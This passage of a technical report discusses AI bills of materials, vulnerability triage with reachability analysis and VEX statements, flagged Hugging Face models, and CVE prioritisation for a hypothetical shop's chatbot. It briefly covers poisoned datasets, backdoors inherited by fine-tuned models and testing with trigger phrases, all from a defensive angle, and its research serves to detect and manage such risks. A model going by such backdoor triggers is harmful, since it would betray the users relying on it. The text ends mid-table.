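| vLLM | `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.28.0` | File hash; requires PyTorch and many others | Library version |
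| Indirect packages | A package URL for each | Which package requires which | Library version |
| Base model | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/chat-8b@4f1c2ab` | Own base model: none declared. Training data: withheld | Base model; dataset, but only as "unknown" |
| Shop's model | Internal version 3; file hash | Derived from chat-8b; fine-tuned on support-chats; adapters: none | Base model and dataset |
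| Dataset | support-chats, commit and hash | Uploading account; original writers unknown | Dataset |
| Commercial model | Provider and model name; date last checked | Exact version unknown; receives customers' questions | None reliably |
| Prompt and chat template | Hash of each; date of last change | Used with the shop's model | None of the three |
| Order tool | Commit in the shop's own repository | Can read orders; list of its libraries | Library version |

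To check whether it runs a particular library version, the shop searches the package URLs in its list, including those of indirect packages. If the list is complete, the shop can trust a negative result.

**Does our model descend from that base model?** The shop starts at its own model and follows the "derived from" link to chat-8b, then to any model that chat-8b came from. A match gives a clear yes. If there is no match, the answer is no, but it is only as reliable as the statement that chat-8b has no base model of its own.

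**Was that dataset used in training?** For support-chats the answer is yes, because the shop fine-tuned the model itself and knows what data it used. For a dataset like LAION-5B the answer is "unknown", because the maker of chat-8b has not published the model's training data. A search tool that returned "no matches" for LAION-5B would mislead the shop.

CISA therefore asks authors to say whether a missing value is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The shop can then ask a supplier for a value it has withheld, without wasting time asking for one the supplier does not know.

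### How programs build inventories, and what they miss

Most SBOMs come from tools that read package lists, source code or finished programs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that these tools often produce different lists for the same software, because each works out dependencies in its own way.

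Radanliev and colleagues' system also monitors a program as it runs. It lists the installed packages, then intercepts libraries and models as they load, which can reveal components that load only at run time. It records each model's architecture, number of parameters and file hash. Finally, it looks up each package in the NVD and OSV, and links the program's results to the inventory by hash.

The paper reports that 96.2% of the system's vulnerability matches were correct and that the system reduced manual oversight by 63%. The first figure covers only the matches the system made, not the vulnerabilities it missed. The system was also tested only on a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated research environment. That workflow was built on XGBoost, which produces far smaller models than those used in chatbots.

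Even a tool that can read every file on the shop's server cannot directly detect what happened to those files before they arrived. It can calculate a hash of the weights, but it has to take the name of the base model from the publisher's description. If the publisher left the name out, it will be missing from the inventory. Merged models are even harder to trace because they combine the weights of several others, and people may have retrained them after the merge.

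The shop's entry for the commercial model goes out of date whenever the provider replaces the model without notice. CISA acknowledges that hosted software may change too often for customers to handle a new SBOM each time, and suggests that providers could offer snapshots through an API. Until the provider does so, the shop can send the model the same test questions every day and record the answers. This might reveal a change, but it would not identify the new model or what went into it.

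Prompts and adapters can change without a new build. If a manager edits the chatbot's instructions in a web dashboard, or an engineer loads an adapter into a running server, a tool that runs at each release will not detect the change. The shop could have the server record the hash of every prompt, template and adapter at startup and whenever one changes. These records would have revealed Mir2k's later switch to harmful chat templates.

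### What the AIRS pilots found

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to use detailed AIBOMs for security and concluded that they were not enough. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) describes three pilots that led to their AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework.

The first pilot, Smurf, produced a form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. The team found that a form could be complete without anyone understanding the model's security. Many answers relied on publishers' statements that nobody could check, and filling in the forms by hand took too much work to continue at scale.

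In the second pilot, OPAL, the team used the form on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and recording the source of each answer and the confidence it deserved. It also recommended separate questions for developers and for organisations that deploy models, because the shop, for example, cannot describe how Meta filtered its training data.

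The third pilot replaced most of the questions with automated checks. The resulting framework has 41 fields, eight of them mandatory. In a demonstration on a compressed version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the checks blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the team had altered a single byte.

Checking what a model had learned was much harder. One test looked for signs of contaminated data in the probabilities that the model gave to 30 pieces of text. Its score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that the test ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test scored 0.646, against 0.512 in a control run. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean items, it caught 50% of the contaminated ones, but the control run reached 26.7%, when chance alone would give about 5%. Thirty items are too few to rely on,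 and Nathanson and colleagues recommend the test only for deciding what to investigate further.

AIRS gains reliability by requiring less information. Its base-model field is recommended but not mandatory, and it has no field for training datasets, so it cannot be used to answer the shop's third question. Leaving out training datasets seems too strict. If a publisher says it trained on a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned, that statement is a good reason to investigate, even though nobody can prove it. An inventory can include such statements as long as it labels them as unverified.

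### Tracing a library flaw to a trained model

An ordinary SBOM of the shop's server lists the software that runs the model but not the software that trained it. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model on a rented machine, using a training library that it has since deleted. If that library had a flaw that let attackers run code during training, someone could have altered the weights, but a search of the server's SBOM would not find the library.

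*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record that keeps this connection. It describes the training data, the training code, the resulting weights and the deployed system as separate objects. Each object has a hash and a signature, and links back to the objects it came from. The record of the training code includes an SBOM for that code.

When a CVE record appears for the training library, a program can follow the links in four steps:

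1. It finds the library in the SBOM of the training code.
2. It finds the training runs that used that code.
3. It finds the weights that those runs produced.
4. It finds the deployed systems that use those weights.

The shop would learn that its chatbot uses weights from a training run exposed to the flaw, but not whether anyone altered them. The inventory would point to the same chatbot even if the flaw could only crash the training program, so an engineer still has to judge whether the flaw could have affected the weights.

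The signatures show only whether someone changed an object after its owner signed it. If the support dataset already contained planted conversations when its owner signed it, every check would pass. Safronov and colleagues present the signatures as a way to detect poisoned data, but they also say that "trusted" does not mean "secure", and that the system assumes honest dataset providers and signers.

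It also has no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from a component found to be compromised. For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data, which weakens the protection considerably. If an attacker changes ten blocks and the sample covers a random 1% of all blocks, the chance that it includes at least one changed block is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

TAIBOM has a public toolkit, but the paper compares TAIBOM's features with those of other formats and does not measure how well it works in practice. The links also go back only as far as suppliers provide them. The shop could create them today for its own fine-tuning, but not for the training of chat-8b.

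### The case for requiring AIBOMs

Suppliers have little reason to provide inventories of AI components unless customers ask for them, and customers find it hard to ask when there is no agreed list of what an inventory should contain. Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend that governments work on both problems at once. Companies, researchers, agencies and users would agree on a short list of fields, while contracts would start requiring suppliers to keep records of their components.

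Proponents expect inventories of AI components to have three benefits. Suppliers of critical systems would have to treat models and data as supply-chain risks. Buyers could tell carefully sourced components from poorly sourced ones, which would reward better suppliers. And everyone could respond faster to new risk information.

Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to set the minimum contents of an AIBOM. After another 180 days, almost two years in total, the official would have to order a change to the procurement rules so that new contracts for AI systems include an AIBOM. Separate contract language, which could apply sooner, would require a supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, tools and services that is good enough to assess new risks promptly. The supplier would not necessarily have to give this inventory to the customer.

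This lighter requirement has precedent. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it, without prescribing a format. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The AI Act requires documentation of training data and its origins, but not an AIBOM as such.

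The AIRS pilots support the objection that long forms are expensive. Friedman and Leiserson accept that vague requirements could make companies collect data of little use, and that differing customer demands would multiply the work. They want a short list of fields that suppliers can mostly fill in automatically. For a company like the shop, the work should be modest, since tools can list the libraries and someone can write the few entries for models and datasets in an afternoon. The work is greater for a supplier with hundreds of models that change every week.

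**Trade secrets.** Many of the largest model developers treat their training data and model lineage as confidential. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these fields in the inventory and have suppliers mark them as unavailable, hoping that the gaps would create pressure for openness. That pressure may be weak if every leading supplier leaves the same gaps. Their proposal to let customers ask specific questions is more promising. A provider could tell a customer whether it had trained on a particular dataset without publishing the whole list, though the customer would have to trust the answer.

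An AIBOM lists what went into a system, but it cannot show how the system behaves at a given moment, especially if the system retrieves documents or uses outside tools. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this, but they also count it as an advantage that a buyer can easily check whether a bill of materials exists and is well-formed. This could encourage buyers to stop there, giving them false assurance, because a file can pass that check even if it lists the wrong base model. For software, CISA suggests checking an SBOM with tools that search the finished program for unlisted components. No comparable tool can reliably list a model's training datasets from its weights.

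## Deciding whether a reported flaw affects a system

When a new CVE record matches an entry in the shop's inventory, the shop knows that it has the component, but not whether anyone could exploit the flaw there. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites research on manually audited repositories that reported a 92% false-positive rate for SBOM-based scanning. Dismissing false alerts saves a lot of work, but wrongly dismissing a real flaw leaves the system exposed with nobody monitoring it, which is much worse than wasting a few hours on a flaw that doesn't matter.

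### Six tests

An engineer can settle the question with up to six tests. A reliable "no" to any of them means the flaw does not affect the system.

| Test | Evidence that settles it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component present? | The installed files or a complete SBOM | The scanner misses a copy inside another package, or confuses two products with similar names |
| Is its version affected? | The version number and any patches added to it | Someone fixed an old version without changing its main number |
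| Is the vulnerable part there? | The code of the installed copy | The CVE record does not name the function at fault |
| Can execution reach it? | A path through the code, or a recording of the program running | The analysis overlooks some calls |
| Can an attacker control the input? | A trace of data from outside the system to the flawed code | The attacker's text arrives by an indirect route |
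| Can the attack get past existing safeguards? | An attempted attack on an isolated copy | The safeguard covers only one route, or someone later turns it off |

The documentation of DevGuard, a tool for managing vulnerabilities, recommends a similar order because the earlier answers are stronger and easier to verify.

Even the first test is harder than it looks, because many Python packages bundle native libraries (compiled code usually written in C or C++), and the operating system's package manager does not track the bundled copies. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI. It found that only 1,878 bundle such libraries directly, but these affect 28% of PyPI through dependencies.

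The version number can also mislead. Linux distributions often backport security fixes, adding them to an old release instead of moving to a new one. Debian 9 still ships version 1.1.0l of the encryption library OpenSSL, but its latest package includes fixes for 25 CVEs found since that release. A scanner that checks only the version number could raise 25 false alarms. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried four existing tools on bundled libraries, at most 32.9% of the flaws each tool reported were actually present.

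PyXSieve, the researchers' own tool, identifies a library's version by hashing the part that Python's packaging tools leave unchanged and looking up the hash in a database of past Linux packages. If there is no match, it runs a short routine that usually gets the version number from the library itself. On 217 libraries, it reported no false flaws and missed 0.5% of the real ones. This test favoured PyXSieve because the same hash lookup supplied the reference answers for 188 of the 217. A better test was a manual check of 97 libraries that had no match in the database, which found that PyXSieve had the right version for all of them.

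For one OpenSSL flaw, each successive check reduced the number of packages that appeared to be affected. Of 241 packages that bundled the library, 179 had an affected version number, but only 102 lacked the fix. In six of those, the researchers found a path from the package's Python code to the flawed function.

The third test removes fewer alerts for Python code than for compiled code, because a compiler may leave out unused functions, whereas installing a Python package normally copies all its source files. An engineer can start looking for the vulnerable part from the code change that fixed it, but Alexopoulos and colleagues note that that change is often unavailable or incomplete.

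In a chatbot, an attacker may control anything the model writes after reading a stranger's text, including the input it passes to a tool. Suppose a shop's order look-up tool has a flaw in the function that reads dates. The model fills in the date from the customer's message, so a customer can influence it. The shop might overlook this because customers never send the tool a date directly.

For the last test, it helps to run the attack with the safeguard on and then off. If the attack fails both times, the attack code may be broken, and the result is not evidence that the safeguard works.

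Running all six tests isn't always worth the time. At the CVE Program's July forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than they would spend fixing it. If the shop can safely install a new release in ten minutes, it should probably do so without running the tests. The tests are most useful when a fix is slow, risky or unavailable. They also matter after a fix if the shop needs to know whether an attacker could already have used the flaw.

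### Reachability analysis and its limits

Reachability analysis automates the fourth test. A program builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and searches it for a path from an entry point to the vulnerable function. In the gateway, for example, the function that receives a request might call one that checks attachments, which calls an image decoder. If the decoder has the flaw, the flaw is reachable. Static analysis builds the graph by reading the code, while dynamic analysis records which functions run.

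Static analysis is difficult in Python because what a program calls can depend on values set while it runs. The terminal recorder asciinema, for example, stores the class for the user's chosen command in a variable, then calls whatever the variable holds. A tool that reads the code can find this call but may be unable to determine which class is called. Python also runs some functions without any visible call, such as when a program reads certain properties of an object.

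Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested how often a "not reachable" verdict is wrong. They used the code-analysis tool Joern to build call graphs of two small command-line programs, asciinema and Sublist3r, and listed every function with no path from an entry point. Then they ran both programs and recorded which functions ran. Of the 123 supposedly unreachable functions in asciinema, 113 ran, 86 of them in the project's own test script. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 ran. A security scanner gave six warnings about code in these programs. The analysis judged the code in five of those warnings unreachable, but all five concerned functions that ran.

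Restoring four missing links in asciinema's call graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable, because each link led to a large part of the program.

These figures are not a general error rate for Python, because the programs are small, one tool built the graphs, and the researchers chose projects in which Joern's call graph differed from one that other people had drawn by hand. But the errors came from ordinary Python constructions that larger programs also use. The researchers also cite a comparison across 39 Python projects in which another tool, PyCG, found only 49% of the calls that happened in practice.

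Plug-ins make the problem worse. If a gateway reads a plug-in's name from a configuration file and then imports it, the source code contains no direct call to that plug-in. A framework can also call a plug-in's methods itself. For CVE-2026-33175, a flaw in the login package oauthenticator, the analysis found no path to the vulnerable class because a framework calls its methods when a program reads a setting. Some model-loading libraries can also download Python code from the model's repository, so the code may not be on the machine when the analysis runs. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) names dynamic imports as an obstacle to joining the call graphs of separate packages, which the shop would need to do for a flaw deep in its dependencies.

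*CAPE* (2026), a tool for ranking vulnerabilities, treats a component with no path from an entry point as not exploitable. That assumption is too strong for Python. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a more cautious rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the call graph around a function looks incomplete. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five that concerned security warnings, because the missing links were several calls away from the functions it examined.

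A recording of the running program is much better evidence, but only for showing that a function is reachable. A function that stays idle during the recording may need an unusual request to run. Alexopoulos and colleagues joined Python call graphs to those of bundled libraries and found 39 packages whose Python code could reach a vulnerable function. For each one, they wrote a short program that called the package and confirmed with a debugger that execution reached the function. The shop can rely on a positive result like that, but unless a second piece of evidence supports a "not reachable" result, it should treat that result only as a reason to look at other alerts first.

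### VEX statements

A supplier often knows the answer to these tests better than its customers do. It can publish the answer as a VEX statement, a machine-readable statement of whether a given product is affected by a given vulnerability. There are four possible statuses:

- **Not affected:** nobody needs to do anything about the vulnerability in this product.
- **Affected:** the vulnerability matters, and users should follow the supplier's advice.
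- **Fixed:** this version contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier does not know yet.

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five standard reasons for "not affected", which correspond closely to the tests:

- **`component_not_present`:** The product does not contain the component. For example, a product with no Java code cannot have the flaw in the Java library Log4j.
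- **`vulnerable_code_not_present`:** The component is there without the faulty code, perhaps because the code first appeared in a later version.
- **`vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path`:** The product never runs the faulty code. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were safe from the Heartbleed flaw for this reason.
- **`vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`:** The code may run, but an attacker cannot influence it in the way the attack requires, unless they also exploit another vulnerability.
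- **`inline_mitigations_already_exist`:** The attacker can influence the code, but a protection built into the product stops the attack, and neither the attacker nor the user can disable it.

Suppliers can publish VEX statements in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for security advisories with a dedicated VEX profile. OASIS, which develops CSAF, says version 2.0 is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. CISA treats the reason for a "not affected" status as optional, but Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* explains that the CSAF profile requires one. The stricter rule is better because it gives customers a reason they can check.

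The same reason can mean different things from different suppliers. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains that the company uses `inline_mitigations_already_exist` when it has backported a fix to one of its hardened container images. Docker does this instead of marking the flaw "fixed" because scanners may not handle that status consistently. The customer is equally safe either way, but someone who took Docker's reason literally would look for a separate protection and not find one.

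Third parties can also write VEX statements, and CISA lets readers decide whether to accept them. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing a statement as a business decision for most suppliers, so a missing statement is not evidence of whether the flaw affects a product.

### A gateway flaw in a disabled endpoint

Suppose a CVE record describes a serious flaw in LiteLLM's file-upload endpoint, the server address that accepts uploaded files. The record covers the shop's version, 1.106.2, and the installed package contains the faulty function. But the shop has never needed uploads, and an engineer disabled the endpoint in the configuration file months ago. The flaw and the endpoint's setting are invented for this example.

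The answer to the first three tests is "yes", so the question is whether execution can reach the function. The configuration file is weak evidence that the endpoint is off, because the gateway may have started before the last edit or taken its settings from somewhere else. A better check is to send a harmless request to the endpoint on the running gateway and confirm that the gateway refuses it. The engineer should then search LiteLLM's code for other callers of the function, since an endpoint that is still on may also call it. The engineer should repeat these checks on every copy of the gateway, including any that developers use for testing.

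If all the checks succeed, the shop can record its chatbot as "not affected", with `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` as the reason. LiteLLM should instead record its own product as "affected", with advice to update or disable the endpoint, because other customers may have uploads enabled. CISA's closest example is a product with a flaw in Windows file sharing. Its ports are disabled, and it counts as unaffected partly because the user cannot enable them.

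CycloneDX has its own list of nine reasons. One of them, `requires_configuration`, describes this case more precisely and also shows later readers that the verdict depends on a setting. CISA's guidance on use cases, published alongside its list of reasons, allows a vulnerability only one status for a given version of a product. If the shop's test gateway has uploads enabled, the shop therefore has to list it as a separate product.

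The verdict holds only as long as nobody can turn the endpoint back on. On a version before 1.83.9, an attacker could have enabled uploads through the permission flaw that Check Point found, and then used the second flaw. CISA's guidance on reasons for such verdicts doesn't cover chained flaws, so the shop has to consider them itself.

### A flagged model with a safe copy

In the second case, a hub scanner flags the shop's base model, chat-8b, because its weights are in a pickle file that could run code when loaded. The chatbot's server loads a Safetensors copy that an engineer made months ago, but the weekly fine-tuning job still downloads the original file.

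The engineer therefore has to assess the server and the fine-tuning job separately, even though they use the same model. The flaw does not affect the server if the pickle file is not on it and the loading command accepts only Safetensors. The flaw does affect the fine-tuning job unless the job loads the file in PyTorch's restricted mode. An inventory that lists only the model's name would not show this difference, so the engineer has to find every program that loads the model and check which file each one opens.

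The flaw may be more dangerous in the fine-tuning job than in the server. The job has access to customers' conversations and perhaps cloud credentials, and it writes the weights that the server will load next. Malicious code in the pickle file could alter those weights, and Safetensors would store the altered weights like any others. The assessment of the server covers code that runs when a model loads, but not the risk from a compromised fine-tuning job.

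The conversion also needs checking. If the engineer loaded the original file without restrictions to convert it, any malicious code in it ran on that machine. The shop should find out whether the file contains such code or only uses a risky format. If it does contain malicious code, the shop has to treat the conversion machine and the converted weights as suspect too.

This flaw has no CVE record, and VEX statements cover specific, known vulnerabilities, so the shop would have to create an identifier for it and keep the two verdicts in its own records.

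### How widely projects use flagged models

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues looked for derived models and also traced where developers use the 16,977 flagged models. Protect AI had flagged these models for unsafe loading, backdoors in their structure or dangerous operations at run time. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find Spaces that use them. Spaces are applications that run on the Hugging Face site.

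| Place | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 models in repositories that produce 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Derived models | 419, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 models in 1,239 applications |

These numbers measure how widely the names appear, but a file can name a model without using it in an exploitable way. The program may never run that line, or it may send text to a hosted copy without opening the model file. The most referenced model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model owned by Hugging Face. It is mainly useful for automatic checks during development, so those mentions are weak evidence of risk to users. The count could also be too low, because the search missed names that a program assembles while running and did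 not cover private code.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how developers use the models. After removing test files, they turned each of the remaining 1,156 Python files, from 817 repositories, into a graph of its code and data flows and searched for recurring structures. Many programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function. Others stored the name in a variable first, passed it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition. These conditions controlled things like whether to download a file again. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

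This result is a little weaker than it sounds, because a search for frequent patterns can miss a check that only a few careful developers perform. The researchers also discarded most text values from the graphs to simplify them. A developer can pin a model to an exact commit by adding its hash as a text value, so the search could have missed one of the simplest safeguards. A company might also check models before they enter an internal registry, and the application's code would show no trace of that check.

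Examining the code that loads a model gives better evidence of risk. For 289 of the flagged models, the researchers compared the type of flaw with the function that loaded the model and found 553 matches. In 533 of these, the program could run code from an unsafe file. The loading function offered no protection in 272 of those cases, and in the other 261 the developer had omitted or disabled the available protection. The researchers also found 48 loading paths that explicitly allowed the model's repository to supply code to run.

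Even this count depends on which version of PyTorch is installed. PyTorch has used its restricted mode by default since version 2.6, so a program that omits the setting may be safe with a current version and unsafe with an old one. The shop can settle this for its own code by checking the version on each machine, but a survey of public repositories cannot determine which versions are installed. The study supports the conclusion that developers widely rely on default settings, but it does not show how many of the 5,040 repositories an attacker could break into.

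### When a derived model inherits a flaw

Whether derived models inherit a flaw from their base model depends on where the flaw is stored. The table follows from how people make and save these models.

| Flaw in the base model | When the derivative has it too |
|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | If someone copies the file unchanged |
| A risky file format | If the maker saves the new weights in the same format |
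| Custom code in the repository | If the derivative copies that code or still loads it from the base model's repository |
| A harmful chat template | If the maker copies the template with the model |
| Hidden operations in the model's structure | Usually, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights and keeps the structure |
| A backdoor or memorised data in the weights | Possibly, because further training may weaken it or leave it intact |

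The first two rows are easy to confuse. Loading a malicious pickle file runs its code on the fine-tuner's machine, but saving the fine-tuned model normally writes a new file without that code. The machine may therefore be compromised even if the derivative is clean. Most of the 24 derivatives of the text classifier in the first section kept its old format. This leaves them at risk, because someone could replace such a file with a malicious one, but it does not mean that they contain an attack.

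Someone who downloads a clean adapter in a safe format still has to load the base model's file, along with any code hidden in it.

A derivative can also be flagged when its parent is not. Of the flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study, 3,765 named a parent, but the study found only 57 whose parent was also flagged. Some parents may not have been scanned. Many makers also probably started from a clean model and introduced the problem themselves by saving it in an unsafe format. Checking only a model's ancestors would miss those cases, and the quickest way to check a derivative's format is to look at its own files.

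To check for a flaw in the weights, the shop has to test its own fine-tuned model with the known trigger phrase or prompt. If the flaw still appears, the model is affected. If it doesn't, the shop has learned only that this wording no longer triggers it.

### Generating VEX statements automatically

Most organisations do not have time to work through the tests for every alert. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that writes VEX statements from an AIBOM and a record of the AI system running.

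The assessment system first records hashes of the software, model files and prompts, together with the rules that limit network access and privileges. It then runs the AI system while monitoring programs log which libraries load, which tools the model calls and which network connections open. Next, it looks up every component in vulnerability databases and checks three conditions: the vulnerable component is present, the AI system used it during the run, and the rules allow the attack. If any condition fails, the status is "not affected". The assessment system writes the result as a signed CSAF document and can repeat the process to check that the result is the same.

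In one example, a tool uses an HTTP library with a flaw that can be exploited only if the tool can make outgoing connections. If a network rule blocks those connections, the system records "not affected". If the tool is making requests, it records "affected". An ordinary SBOM match would give the same alert in both cases. According to Radanliev and colleagues, the added information changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific parts such as models, prompts and tool connections.

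The system was tested on about 10,000 component entries, of which 62% came from real container images and public SBOMs and the rest were synthetic. Its precision, the share of "affected" verdicts that were correct, was 0.96, compared with 0.71 for plain SBOM matching. Its recall, the share of affected cases it found, was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for plain matching.

These scores measure agreement with the system's own three-condition rules, not how often the verdicts would be right in practice. No independent set of correct answers existed, so the researchers used the rules' output as the standard, and a trained classifier scored 0.96 and 0.92 against it. If the rules wrongly treat an unused tool as safe, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this tests internal consistency. Repeating the process 100 times produced identical documents,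 which is useful for an audit, but any wrong verdict would be repeated too.

The system's most serious weakness is its treatment of missing evidence. When the researchers deleted 10% to 30% of the logged events, the rules tended towards "not affected", which the paper describes as conservative and as a "safety floor". For security, this default is unsafe, because the missing events may include the activity that makes a flaw exploitable. Suppose the shop's chatbot has a refund tool that customers use mainly in January. A recording from November might contain no refund requests, and the system would then mark the shop as "not affected" by a flaw in the tool's library. The natural status for missing evidence is "under investigation", but the system produces only "affected", "not affected" and "fixed".

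An enforced rule is much better evidence that a system is not affected than a log showing that the vulnerable function hasn't run. If the network blocks all outgoing connections, an attack that needs one will fail however unusual the customer's request is. The shop could reasonably accept an automatic "not affected" verdict on that basis, as long as it expires when someone changes the rule. An engineer should review any verdict based only on the function not having run.

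The signature on an automatic statement identifies the system that issued it, but a program cannot be held responsible for a mistake. CISA treats every VEX statement as its author's assertion, which readers may accept or reject. If LiteLLM issued a wrong statement, LiteLLM would be responsible for correcting it, but the shop would still have to deal with the break-in. If the shop's own system issued the statement, the shop would be responsible for both. It should therefore name an employee to approve the rules for automatic dismissals and regularly check a sample of the dismissed alerts. Otherwise, a scanner that accepts VEX statements could hide an alert that no human has seen.

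## Ranking what to fix first

Once the shop has dismissed the alerts that don't affect it, it may still have more flaws than its engineers can fix that week. Four public tools can help them choose an order, but they measure different things and often disagree. In late August 2026, attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. One tool rated it close to the maximum, while the other three gave little reason to hurry.

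### What each tool measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw would be if someone exploited it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Version 3, the most widely used, adds a score for ease of exploitation to a score for damage. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) gives the values for the Langflow flaw:

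- **Exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The last four numbers mean that the attack works over a network, is simple, and needs neither an account nor any action by a user.
- **Impact:** 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. This is the value for a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Organisations can adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the published score normally doesn't reflect them. People also fill in the form inconsistently. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings differed from one another's and from their own earlier ones. At the CVE Program's July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a number without making it assess each part of the form.

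The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A model trained on past attacks updates the estimate daily, using evidence such as published exploit code and attacks that sensors detect. The score doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do. The Langflow flaw scored 2.3% on 29 August, higher than the scores of about 82% of flaws. If its score stayed the same for a year, which Hellsten and colleagues call a naive assumption, the chance of exploitation during that year would be 1 − (1 − 0.0234)^(365/30), or about 25%.

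CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a flaw to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy before it can be listed in the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws. An attack on a decoy counts as exploitation, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. CISA had not listed CVE-2026-0768 by 1 September, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026). The lack of a clear remedy may have been one reason, because Langflow had strengthened the affected code that day but had not confirmed that the flaw was closed.

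Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. CISA's version has four inputs:

- whether there is no known exploit, a public demonstration or active exploitation;
- whether an attacker could automate the attack;
- whether the attacker would gain partial or total control;
- how much an attack would harm the organisation's mission and the public's well-being (low, medium or high).

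The outcome is Track (fix on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, but watch closely), Attend (fix sooner than normal) or Act (fix as soon as possible, with senior managers involved). CISA publishes answers to the first three questions for many CVE records, and each organisation answers the fourth.

CISA recorded no exploitation of the Langflow flaw, and judged that an attack could be automated and would give the attacker total control. With a medium impact on the mission, the outcome is Track. If only the first answer changes, to "active exploitation", the outcome becomes Act. CISA recorded its answers on 24 January, and they were still in the record after the attacks began. An organisation that copied them without checking the date would have left an urgent flaw to be fixed on its normal schedule.

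CISA now applies similar reasoning to US federal agencies. In March it gave them two weeks to fix another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026). A June directive replaced such deadlines with a 16-tier scheme based on exposure, exploitation, automation and technical impact. The security company Tenable explains that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in. According to CyberScoop, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

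### Langflow flaws missing from CISA's catalogue

*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by mid-August, before the attacks on CVE-2026-0768. VulnCheck, the authors' employer, knew of only one such flaw before 2026. CISA had added six of the 12 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) and Security Affairs confirm three of those six listings.

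CISA listed one flaw on the same day as VulnCheck and CVE-2026-33017 six days later, but took 157 days to list CVE-2026-0770. Six others were missing from CISA's catalogue, including two of the three Langflow flaws through which VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks. CISA's rules count attacks on decoys, so the gap probably comes from its other conditions for listing a flaw or from how evidence reaches it. VulnCheck sells a competing catalogue and benefits from such comparisons, but a company running Langflow would still have wanted the earlier warning.

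A listing is therefore a strong reason to act, but a missing listing is only weak evidence that a flaw can wait. CVSS would have ranked all 12 flaws highly, since the lowest score was 8.4, but it is difficult to use because so many other flaws also score highly.

### How well the scores pick out exploited flaws

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested what would happen if a team could examine only 5% of new flaws. They took CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They removed flaws that CISA had already listed, which left 38,368. Then they selected the top 1,919 by CVSS and the top 1,919 by EPSS, and counted how many in each group CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days. They repeated the test for CVEs published in the first quarter of 2026.

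| Publication period | Flaws CISA later listed | In the EPSS selection | In the CVSS selection | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
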